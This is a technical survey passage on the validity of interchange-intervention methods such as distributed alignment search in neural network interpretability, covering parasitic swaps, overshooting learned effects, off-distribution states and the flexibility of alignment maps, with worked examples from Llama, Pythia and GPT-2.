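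For a variable with values 0 and 1, a direction a is discriminative if every state whose input has the value 1 lies above a threshold δ_a along it, and every state whose input has the value 0 lies below −δ_a. A direction b is a steering direction if any state above a threshold δ_b along it makes the network give the output that the high-level model predicts for the value 1, and any state below −δ_b produces the output for the value 0. An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses a to move states along b, even though the network processes the two directions independently.

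They illustrate this with an English language model that has one extra neuron. The neuron is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A third direction lies halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A swap along it can make the subject's gender decide the verb's number, a rule that no competent model follows. "The man next to the counter" then continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

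Their main theorem says when an invertible linear map can find a parasite. The proof builds an oblique swap. If a and b are perpendicular, it takes the form

h′ = h_b + (a + λb)(a·h_s − a·h_b)

The number λ sets how far the state moves along b for a given difference along a. It has to satisfy two conditions:

λ × spread < gap

λ × 2δ_a > m + δ_b

The spread is the largest difference along a between two states with the same value of the variable. The gap is the smallest distance along b from any natural state to a steering threshold, and m is the largest distance along b from any natural state to zero. The first condition ensures that swaps between inputs with the same value don't cross a threshold. The second ensures that swaps between inputs with different values always do. A suitable λ exists if

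gap/spread > (m + δ_b)/(2δ_a)

The theorem also covers directions that are not perpendicular, provided they don't lie on the same line.

The theorem also requires the network to give the high-level model's answer without a swap. The proof shows that a swap between inputs with the same value leaves the network's answer unchanged, so if that answer differed from the model's before the swap, it still does afterward. This happens with the gender rule. Copying "feminine" from one sentence to another should produce a plural verb, but the network keeps its ordinary singular. The theorem therefore applies fully only where the network already performs the task, which is also where a parasite is most likely to mislead.

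A second theorem covers rotations. Its conditions are stricter because a rotation allows only orthogonal swaps, which can't amplify a small difference. The mixed direction moves the state along b by half the sum of the differences along a and b. For this to be enough, δ_a must exceed m + δ_b, and states with the same value must be close together along both directions.

An imaginary adding network shows how orthogonal and oblique swaps differ. Its state (d, s) is (1, 0) when the ones digits produce a carry and (−1, 0) when they don't. The answer rises by 10 if s goes above 3 and falls by 10 if s goes below −3. An orthogonal swap from "carry" to "no carry" changes s by at most 1, so the answer stays the same. An oblique swap that measures d and moves along (1, 2) takes the state from (1, 0) to (−1, −4), so the answer falls by 10. Copying both coordinates gives (−1, 0), which leaves the answer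 unchanged.

Sutter and colleagues then searched for the gender rule in real models. Their alignment map rotates the state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, one of which the experimenter swaps. In Pythia-1b, this swap had a strong effect on held-out sentences. In Qwen2-1.5b too, it had a larger effect than a swap after a rotation alone, with a best log odds-ratio of 2.83 against 2.03. But in GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone did just as well, with a best log odds-ratio of 2.53, or about 13 times the odds. Standard DAS can therefore also make a model appear to follow a rule that nobody believes it follows.

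In another of their tests, Llama-3.1-8B had to give the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". They trained a swap to make the topic, food or entertainment, control the answer. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, the swap raised the probability of the target answer relative to the other answer by a factor of about 37, so testing on held-out words did not expose the problem.

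### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would propose that gender controls the number of a verb, so a misleading swap result there does little harm. The carry in addition is a more serious case because it is a plausible variable with a natural absent value. For example, 27 + 64 has a carry because the ones digits add up to 11, while 18 + 11 has none because they add up to 9. Under the high-level model, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

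*MIB* made this variable one of its test cases. Its high-level model computes the last digit from the ones digits alone and adds the carry to the two tens digits. Half the test pairs are random. The others, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, have the same tens digits, and the swap should always change the answer. A swap that did nothing would be right for about half the random pairs and none of the others, or about 25% overall.

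In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS had an IIA of 54% averaged across layers and 65% at the best layer. Copying the whole state gave 35% and 45%, and a learned selection of individual neurons gave 47% and 58%. In Gemma-2, which splits numbers into single digits, results were at chance. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly, and predicts that beating these scores will require real progress.

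The benchmark later became a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on the earlier results for locating variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. But the benchmark scores a method by whether its swaps change the answer as predicted, and swaps that work through unrelated directions can do that too.

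Sutter and colleagues show that this is a danger for the carry. They trained their map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others, so the objection about training and testing on a single pair doesn't apply. Rotations could not reliably control the carry in Llama, but their slightly more flexible map could, and worked best at layer 20. This swap and the gender swap both act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended running DAS to reduce the risk of illusions.

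One way to test whether Llama needs the two-dimensional subspace found with the map is to remove it. Setting the state's component in that plane to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes gave 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials.

If this plane were Llama's only source for the carry, accuracy should have fallen much further. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a network that never carried would be right about 55% of the time. Llama's accuracy fell by 0.3 points. That is slightly more than for random planes, so the subspace may play a small role, but Llama can evidently add without it.

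A small fall doesn't prove that Llama normally works without the plane. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for the removal of a component, which is the effect *The Hydra Effect* is named after. Perhaps the plane normally supplies the carry, and other parts of the network supply it when the plane is empty.

### Mapping the plane

Plots of the plane give evidence that doesn't depend on removing anything. For each point in the plane, Sutter and colleagues took a random test question, moved its state to that point and recorded how the answer changed. The states of questions with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay on either side, along the other diagonal.

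According to this map, moving a question with a carry to where the questions without one naturally lie should not change its answer. The learned swap lowers the answer by 10 because it copies only one slanted coordinate, which pushes the state out of the central region, as in the imaginary network. If Llama has other copies of the carry that override this one, that could be why the answer doesn't change within the central region. Even then, the natural difference between the groups in this plane would not decide the answer.

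By contrast, subject number is a genuine variable in ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. The states of singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively, so moving a state from one group to the other changes the verb.

Sutter and colleagues treat a right angle between the discriminative and steering directions as a sign of a parasite. The position of the natural states relative to the boundaries between regions seems a better sign, because it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the plane changes the angles in it but moves the states and boundaries together.

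Using the same layer and the same kind of map, they also trained swaps in which a change in the carry should change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of tests. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the answer because the ones digits produce a carry. If the search can find that rule just as easily, its success with 10 is little evidence that Llama uses a carry at layer 20.

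This is probably the strongest evidence that the carry swap is parasitic. We know in advance that gender and verb number are unrelated, but a carry should add 10, so we need these experiments to argue that the carry swap is parasitic too. Llama may also have finished most of the sum by layer 20. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, swaps of the starting month in the same model mostly stopped working after layer 18, although that was a different task. If the sum is mostly finished by layer 20, the state could still contain a trace of whether the ones digits produced a carry, along with directions that shift the completed answer.

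None of this shows that Llama has no carry variable. It could compute one earlier, or represent it non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

### When "no carry" looks like a cause

The parasitic swap can seem to confirm an explanation that the map of the plane suggests is wrong. Suppose somebody says Llama answered 29 to 18 + 11, and not 39, because there was no carry. To test this, an investigator copies "carry" from 27 + 64 into the run on 18 + 11. The parasitic swap produces 39, as the explanation predicts, so the investigator concludes that the absence of a carry, as the state at layer 20 represents it, caused the answer. The map suggests that Llama would still have answered 29 if its state at that layer had looked like that of a question with a carry.

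Separate scores for installing the absence and installing the presence would not reveal the mistake. A parasite can change the answer both ways when the base and source differ and leave it unchanged when they match, so it can pass in all four cells. A verdict that stays the same in every equivalent description of the network can still be wrong, because a parasite works just as well after we rewrite the state and translate the swap accordingly. Independence from the choice of basis removes one source of error, but it doesn't establish whether the network connects the two directions or only the swap does.

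The ones digits do affect the answer. If 18 + 11 had been 18 + 13, the right answer would have been 31, and Llama would almost certainly have given it. The same is true of any network that adds correctly, with or without a carry variable. The mistake is to treat the swap's success at layer 20 as good evidence that a particular part of the hidden state passes "no carry" on to the answer.

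## Comparing a learned swap with the whole state and with natural states

An investigator with a successful swap can also ask, without choosing any axes, whether the swap changes the output more than copying the entire state would, and whether it leaves the network in a state that ordinary inputs produce.

Whole-state patching replaces h_b with h_s. It uses no projection, so its effect stays the same when the states are written in other coordinates, even ones that stretch or bend the space. It also requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose it as the reference for every learned swap at the same place.

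### How a part can exceed the whole

Learned swaps often have a larger effect than copying the whole state. On CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high, even though the whole state includes the direction that DAS copies.

Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. The total effect T is the change in z when the source input replaces the base input, and G is the change in z when the whole state at one location is patched. At the readout, the last state before the output, G equals T because the output depends only on that state. Copying every position of a layer at once also changes z by T. At a single position inside the network, G can differ from T, so it has to be measured.

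If the difference Δ = h_s − h_b is small, the effect of a swap depends only on Δ and the gradient w, which gives the change in z per unit of movement in each direction. Copying the whole state changes z by w·Δ. A swap along a direction d of length one moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so it changes z by (w·d)(d·Δ). For any set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ that spans the space,

(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·Δ) = w·Δ

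The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole state changes z by 1. A swap along the line at 22.5° to the first axis changes z by 1.207, and a swap along the perpendicular line changes it by −0.207. The 22.5° swap has a larger effect than copying the whole state because it moves the state by 0.354 along the second axis, where the base and source do not differ. This is a milder form of the mixing that produces the dormant-pathway illusion.

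If all pairs share one gradient direction, and θ is its angle to the average difference between source and base, the best single direction reaches

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. This is 1.207 at 45°. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° at the readout, for which the formula gives 3.3.

### What the training objective rewards

The cross-entropy loss that DAS normally uses keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer approaches 1, even if the network is much less certain on the source input. Minimizing this loss therefore favors a direction that overshoots.

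One test task uses film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source input changes the expected word from "great" to "terrible". At the readout of Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS with cross-entropy had an effect of 3.0 T on this task. Across six small models, the effect ranged from 2.0 T to 4.8 T.

An overshoot of this size matters when the swap installs an absence. In the earlier example, the odds are 9 to 1 for "any" with a licensor and 4 to 1 for "some" without one, so T is log 36. A swap with an effect of 3 T would make "some" 5,184 times as probable as "any", whereas actually removing the licensor makes it only four times as probable. The swap would still count as a success under IIA, because "some" is the predicted answer.

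To test whether the objective caused the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS from the same starting directions with a loss that penalized the squared difference between the swap's effect and T for each pair. Across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, the effect then differed from T by a median of 3.0%. With cross-entropy, the median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across models. Since only the loss had changed, this is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the loss.

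They also considered whether another difference between the inputs was weakening the whole state's effect. CausalGym's agreement pairs differ in the noun itself as well as its number ("senators" and "minister"). Pairs that differed only in number gave almost the same excess.

Testing on new inputs doesn't remove the excess either, because a swap that overshoots on every input of a given kind will also overshoot on new inputs of that kind. On held-out prompts about facts such as a city's continent, DAS still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. But Kumon and Yanaka (2026) changed the inputs more in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, testing sentences with both new vocabulary and new templates. DAS failed to generalize to these sentences, whereas copying whole components without any training gave consistent results.

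### Places where the whole state has no effect

Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two kinds of swap at 18,221 combinations of word region and layer in six small models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of them. Using T as the target for the squared error no longer helped, because one word at one layer normally produces only part of T. When they used G as the target instead, the effect was close to G. Swapping along the difference between average states, which requires no training, also had an effect close to G.

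A word may have little effect by itself because another word carries the same information. They therefore measured each location's effect alone and how much it added when copied together with one other region of the same layer, and used the larger of the two as a stricter reference, G\*. At 4,300 locations, the DAS effect was significant although G\* was not significantly above zero. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04 T), but a tenth exceeded 0.43 T.

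Much of the excess comes from attention. A later word draws information from earlier words in proportion to its attention weights. Copying the whole state of an earlier word may leave its weight low, but swapping along a learned direction can raise the weight, so the later word draws on it more. Freezing the attention weights at their values from the base run removed about three quarters of the total DAS effect at the 4,300 locations. With the same freeze, whole-state patching kept about 90% of its effect over all locations.

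The missing-licensor task shows how this can mislead. In Pythia-1b, the effect of whole-state patching moves along the path that Arora and colleagues mapped, from the first word ("No" or "The") to "that", "has" and the main verb. The first word has the largest effect only up to layer 3. In layers 6 to 8, patching the whole state at the first word has an effect of at most 0.06 T, but DAS produces an effect of 1.1–1.4 T there. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of that DAS effect.

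At layer 8, replacing everything the network has computed for "No" with everything it has computed for "The" changes almost nothing. The absence of a licensor still affects the answer, but later layers get that information from other words. An investigator relying on DAS would wrongly conclude that the network still uses "The" at layer 8 to detect that the licensor is missing.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a three-step check for any learned effect e:

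1. Measure G\* at the same location, with a confidence interval.
2. Report the ratio e/G\*. If it is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If G\* is not clearly above zero but e is, do not treat e as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also advise freezing attention in every case. The table shows the results of the check for the film review and, in the last row, for "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". Effects are multiples of T.

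| Location | Learned effect e | G\* | e/G\* | Share of e lost when attention is frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | at most 0.04 | – | 12% |

The first word of the licensor task falls under step 2, not step 3, because its whole-state effect is tiny but significantly above zero. Testing only whether the whole state has any effect would miss the problem.

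The check measures the size of an effect, which doesn't establish whether the direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network from the previous section, swapping along the misleading direction gives an output of 5, the same as copying the whole state, so its ratio is exactly one. Conversely, swapping along the name-order direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than copying the whole state, although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the direction was faithful.

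### Running every pair both ways

For each pair, Tanyel and Ayvaz usually include a second pair with the base and source exchanged, so that the swapped-in value comes from an input without the feature as often as from one with it. This changes both what DAS learns and how an investigator scores it.

Kumon and Yanaka built eight constructions in which "any" or "ever" needs a licensor, including "if" against "while" and "only" against "even". In the one-directional version of these pairs, the base sentence always has the licensor and the source never does, so every swap transfers the absence of a licensor. The swap should make "ever" less likely. But even with a licensor, the models in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests gave "ever" a median probability of only 0.003–0.006. Lowering such a small probability further barely reduces the cross-entropy loss, and the search mostly raises the probability of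 the source's word, such as "still".

For the direction with the largest effect, 79–95% of the change in log odds came from making "ever" less likely. For cross-entropy DAS, this share was 56–86 percentage points smaller. Its swap could therefore produce the predicted word without doing much to rule out "ever", which is the effect a missing licensor has.

Mirrored pairs correct this because the search is also rewarded for raising "ever" when the swap installs a licensor. To first order, a direction that does this lowers "ever" by the same amount when the swap is reversed. Large changes may not be symmetrical, so the two swaps still need separate scores.

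Kumon and Yanaka avoid relying on the alternative word by tracking only the one that needs a licensor. Their score for a pair is

log [ (p₁/p₀) × (p₀′/p₁′) ]

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of "any" in the sentences with and without a licensor. After the swaps, p₀′ is its probability in the sentence that has gained a licensor, and p₁′ its probability in the one that has lost it. Both directions enter the score, but they are easy to separate. To test the absence alone, an investigator can compare p₁′ with p₀ and check that "any" has become as unlikely as it is in a sentence that really has no licensor, and no more unlikely than that.

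### States that no input produces

A swap can have an effect of the right size and still put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. In the three-neuron network, every input x produces a state of the form (x, 0, x), but the misleading swap produces (3, 2, 1). Comparing the swapped state with natural states reveals this problem, which the whole-state comparison does not detect.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that copying coordinates from one state to another tends to create states that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. More generally, coordinate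 swaps between states in a set always produce states in that set only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. If the set is also convex, it must be a box aligned with the axes.

The conjunction network meets this condition in its rotated coordinates, where the natural states are the four combinations of 0 and 1, so every rotated swap ends in a natural state. But copying the first neuron from (0, 1) into (1, 1) gives the state (−0.34, 1.28), which no input produces. In a language model, a condition may be absent only from certain kinds of sentence. Copying "absent" into another kind can produce a combination that the network has never processed.

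Whether a state is natural does not depend on the coordinates, because changing them transforms the natural states and the altered state in the same way. But in a large network an altered state almost never matches a recorded one exactly, so in practice the investigator has to measure how close it is to the recorded states. Stretching the coordinates changes that distance, although rotating them does not.

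Grant and colleagues compared natural states with states altered by DAS on Alpaca's price task, by adding the difference between two average states, and by rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder. They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, roughly how far one set of points has to move to become the other. In each case the altered states were farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

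### Harmless and harmful departures

A swap can still be valid if it produces a state outside the natural ones. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless for a claim about the later computation if that computation ignores it. One of their examples is a subspace that affects the output only through its sign. Suppose a coordinate is positive when a sentence contains a negation and, when it doesn't, is −1 in short sentences and −3 in long ones. Copying −3 into a short sentence creates an unfamiliar state, but the later layers depend only on the sign, so they still respond correctly to "no negation".

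A departure is pernicious if it produces the expected answer through a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Their example has four inputs, three ReLU units and no negative weights on the way out:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above zero, and class B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit u₃ is zero in all four states.

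To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This sets u₁ and u₂ to zero and u₃ to 0.5, so the network outputs A only because of u₃, which no natural input activates. If B represents the presence of a condition and A its absence, the experiment seems to install the absence, but it does so through a unit that stays inactive when the condition is really absent.

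In an extended version of the network, a value from the context can lead to a third answer, C. The altered state gives C once that value exceeds 0.75, whereas natural A states give C only above 1.25. A swap that passes in one context can therefore fail in another, which is a reason to test an installed absence in varied sentences.

### Training swaps to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce these departures with an additional training term, the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they take natural states from inputs that already have the combination of values that the swap should create, and average them to get a target h_CL. If h′ is the altered state, the loss is

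½‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They multiply it by an adjustable weight and add it to the usual DAS loss. For a swap that installs "no negation", the target would be an average over sentences without a negation that match the base in every other high-level variable.

On Alpaca's price task, small weights brought the altered states closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. A second version applies only to the learned subspaces and replaces the usual loss entirely. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 0.997 with the usual loss and 0.9988 with the new one.

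The new loss also did better when the alignment was learned on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance in training was associated with a lower IIA on the new classes (slope −0.34). At that slope, reducing the distance by 0.025, about what the loss achieved on the original task, corresponds to a small gain in IIA of less than one percentage point.

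An average of natural states may also be a poor target. In the ReLU example, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero at that average, so the network would choose B.

### When distance is a poor guide

One might measure how far each altered state lies from the natural ones and trust the closest. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this approach by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary test sentence but can become active during an intervention. Switching them off shows whether a successful swap depended on them.

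On a task about "he" and "she", swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to the natural states than swaps that succeeded through the network's own mechanism. On two standard distance measures, the chance that a planted-pathway swap was the farther of the two was only 21–46%, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, whereas the network's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

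A test further along the network worked better. It limited each later neuron's value to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the swap's effect disappeared. By the same measure, this identified the wrong successes 82–100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual, at 39–70% in the three larger models. The test relies on the neuron axes, which is reasonable at these units because a non-linear function acts on each one separately.

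Penalizing unusual activity in later layers during DAS training also helped. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, with planted pathways that push individual neurons outside their range, the penalty cut the share of successful swaps that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not work when DAS was barred from the directions that the network uses. Between 17% and 41% of swaps still succeeded, and at least 92% of those relied mainly on the planted pathways.

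In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring, but the test could easily have missed pathways that keep every neuron within its range. When such pathways were planted, it caught at most 2.6% of wrong successes.

### Checking an installed absence

Both comparisons need an input that lacks the condition but otherwise matches the base. In the sentence task, removing both instances of "not" from the base about people not playing sitars gives such an input, and its right answer is "entails". The source about a car and a taxi is a worse reference because its word relation is different from the base's.

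An investigator can copy the whole state from this third input and record how much the log odds of "entails" rise. The learned swap should raise them by no more than that. The state created by the swap should resemble the third input's state, at least in the parts that later layers use. Later neurons should stay within their ranges for sentences without a negation. The comparison sentences should use the same construction as the base, since Kumon and Yanaka found no mechanism common to all their licensor constructions.

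The carry in addition is a harder case. We could remove the carry from 27 + 64 by using 20 + 61 as the matching input, since it has the same tens digits and its sum ends in the same digit, but it has no carry. Copying its whole state late in the network might change 91 to 81 because that state already contains the finished answer. The parasitic carry swap could then have an effect of exactly the right size. Only the comparison with natural states would provide evidence against it, because the swap moves the state out of the region where sums with and without a carry normally lie.

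## How flexible the alignment map may be

Whether a swap succeeds depends on which alignment maps the investigator allows. If the class of maps is wider, the result depends less on how the hidden states are described. Making the result fully independent of the description seems to require allowing every invertible function, including those that bend the space of hidden states or scatter its points, but then some map will almost always make the swap succeed.

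### Why an unrestricted map always fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any high-level model with the right outputs is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. This means that some alignment map gives every swap the effect that the high-level model predicts. The model's outputs have to be right only when nobody intervenes, and its internal variables can be almost anything. The theorem has five assumptions:

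1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each high-level variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
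5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

The conjunction network, which outputs True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, shows how the proof works. If its four inputs are numbered 1 to 4, the alignment map can give the hidden state of input i the new coordinates (i, i), so that each coordinate identifies the whole input. With input 1 as the base and input 2 as the source, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2, 1).

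No input produces (2, 1), so we can choose which hidden state the map turns it back into. We can choose h = (1, 1), which has a sum of 2, if the high-level model predicts True, and (0.5, 0.5) if it predicts False. There are only 12 such mixed pairs and infinitely many unused states on each side of the threshold, so we can give every pair the answer that the high-level model predicts and still have an invertible map. Requiring the map to be smooth wouldn't prevent this, because a smooth invertible map of the plane can take any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

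The general proof repeats this layer by layer. The alignment map works like a lookup table. One coordinate identifies the source, another identifies the base, and the map returns the high-level model's answer for that combination. The network only has to turn the chosen state into an output.

This invalidates a test of absence. The network outputs False on (0, 0), and would still do so if the first condition held, because the second condition also fails. A rival high-level model could have a variable V that is normally 1 if the first condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. This model outputs the right answer when V matches the input's first condition, as it always does without an intervention, and the opposite answer otherwise. It therefore predicts that setting V to 1 in the run on (0, 0) changes False to True, as if the absence of the first condition had made the difference.

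With an unrestricted map, the rival and the ordinary conjunction both score 16 out of 16. The same is true if V is any other yes-or-no property of the input, such as whether a sentence has an even number of letters. Every hypothesised absence would then count as a cause, though a model in which the same variable has no effect would fit just as well.

Even a much simpler re-description can turn an idle component into a cause. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that takes two pairs of objects and checks whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One component, L, records whether the left pair matches. Another, A, computes the answer directly from all four objects. The output copies A, so L has no effect on it.

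Let R be 1 if L and A are equal and 0 otherwise, so that R indicates whether the right pair matches. L and R together contain the same information as L and A, but in this description the output depends on L. To change L while keeping R fixed, an experimenter also has to change A to the new answer, so the intervention itself makes the change that the explanation attributes to L.

### What flexible maps find in practice

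A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues searched for non-linear maps by gradient descent. They used reversible networks, which split the state into two parts and alternately add to each part an amount that depends on the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes the map.

Sutter and colleagues first used the equality task from the original DAS experiments, in which Geiger and colleagues found that the IIA of rotations fell from 1.00 at layer 1 to about 0.5 at layer 3. Sutter and colleagues reproduced this decline with rotations, but their non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA at all three layers. The non-linear map's results therefore provide no evidence that the network has combined the two equalities by layer 3.

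They also tested networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they don't solve the task. But a swap between two different inputs can create a new combination of coordinates, and the map can turn that combination into a state that produces the desired output.

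Geiger and colleagues had run a similar check with rotations. In random networks, DAS could raise the IIA only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They concluded that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure, but its success in large layers makes this less reassuring. An 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional space takes 64 numbers to specify, whereas an 800-dimensional subspace of a 1,600-dimensional space takes 640,000. Requiring the map to be a rotation is therefore much less restrictive in a large language model than in a small layer.

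Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences like those in the GPT-2 name-order experiment. The high-level variable is again whether the repeated name came first or second. They used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a non-linear map, the IIA was perfect in untrained models of all four sizes. However, with one of five random seeds for the largest model, the search found no alignment, even with complex maps.

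Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One high-level model has a variable for whether the middle pair matches and another for whether at least one outer pair does. The other has a variable for whether the first and middle pairs both match and another for whether the middle and last pairs both match. The researchers trained one network to follow each model, so that swapping particular neurons had the effects specified by that model.

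With rotations, the model built into the network had a perfect IIA at the chosen layer, while the alternative model reached only about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With a non-linear map, both models had a perfect or nearly perfect IIA. If only the outer pairs match, the answer is False in the first model because the middle pair doesn't match, but the second model has no variable for the middle pair alone. The non-linear test could not show which explanation was right, even though the researchers had built one of them into the network.

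Flexible maps sometimes fail. In the trained equality network, the IIA for a variable that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A check of 1,280,000 inputs found no two with the same hidden state, so identical states were not the reason. But the closest states that shared both equality values were about 20 times closer together than the closest states that did not at layer 1, and about 45 times closer at layer 3.

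When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted over 99% of them, but when they used the full 1,280,000, it never fitted more than 55%. They attribute the failure to the map's limited capacity. A negative result from a non-linear search may therefore be due more to the size of the map than to the network.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

One response is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Geiger and colleagues define implementation so that a network implements a high-level model only relative to a chosen class of permitted re-descriptions. In favour of linear maps, they mention that later parts of a system can easily read linearly decodable information. They also knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks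 had learned such representations.

Sutter and colleagues are more doubtful. They cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear swap may still work on such shapes. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, so a linear swap can copy the whole plane. But swapping a single direction may not be enough.

The network's own symmetries give a better reason to stop at linear maps. In the residual stream, in attention value vectors and at ReLU units, the coordinate changes that the weights can absorb are all linear, so allowing every invertible linear map covers them. The hidden state can also be described in nonlinear coordinates, but the weights generally can't absorb that change to give an equivalent network of the same kind. Independence from the choice among equivalent networks seems a more sensible goal than independence from every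 possible description.

A linear restriction also rules out the rival model of the conjunction network. Under that model, copying V from (1, 0) into (0, 0) changes False to True, and so does copying it from (0, 0) into (1, 0), so both swaps would have to raise the output. But exchanging base and source reverses the movement of a linear swap, so if one swap raises the output, the other lowers it. The same argument rules out a linear swap of the idle component in the circuit.

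However, the argument relies on a linear final step. In deeper networks, linear swaps can still work through unrelated directions, as the parasitic carry swap did. Restricting the map to be linear can also hide a real variable, because a negative result then depends on the assumption that the network encodes that variable linearly. If the network encodes "no carry" non-linearly, a linear swap may fail to install it, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the absence made no difference.

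### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A lookup table fails on inputs it doesn't contain, so an investigator can rule one out by requiring the map to generalise. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the non-linear map no longer worked in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA, and a rotation did reasonably well. The alignment in the untrained model had probably depended on memorised names.

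The equality task shows that this requirement is not enough. Its objects are random vectors, so the test inputs contain objects absent from the map's training data. The non-linear map still exceeded 80% in a random network. The two rival models in the three-pair task also passed when tested on new inputs. Generalisation rules out memorisation of the training examples, but the map may itself have learned to solve the task.

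The choice of new inputs also matters, since new sentences did not expose the problem with names. A map for "no negation" should be required to work on negating words and sentence constructions absent from its training data. Even then, success would not rule out every parasitic swap, because the gender and topic swaps described earlier also worked on held-out examples.

### Preferring simpler maps

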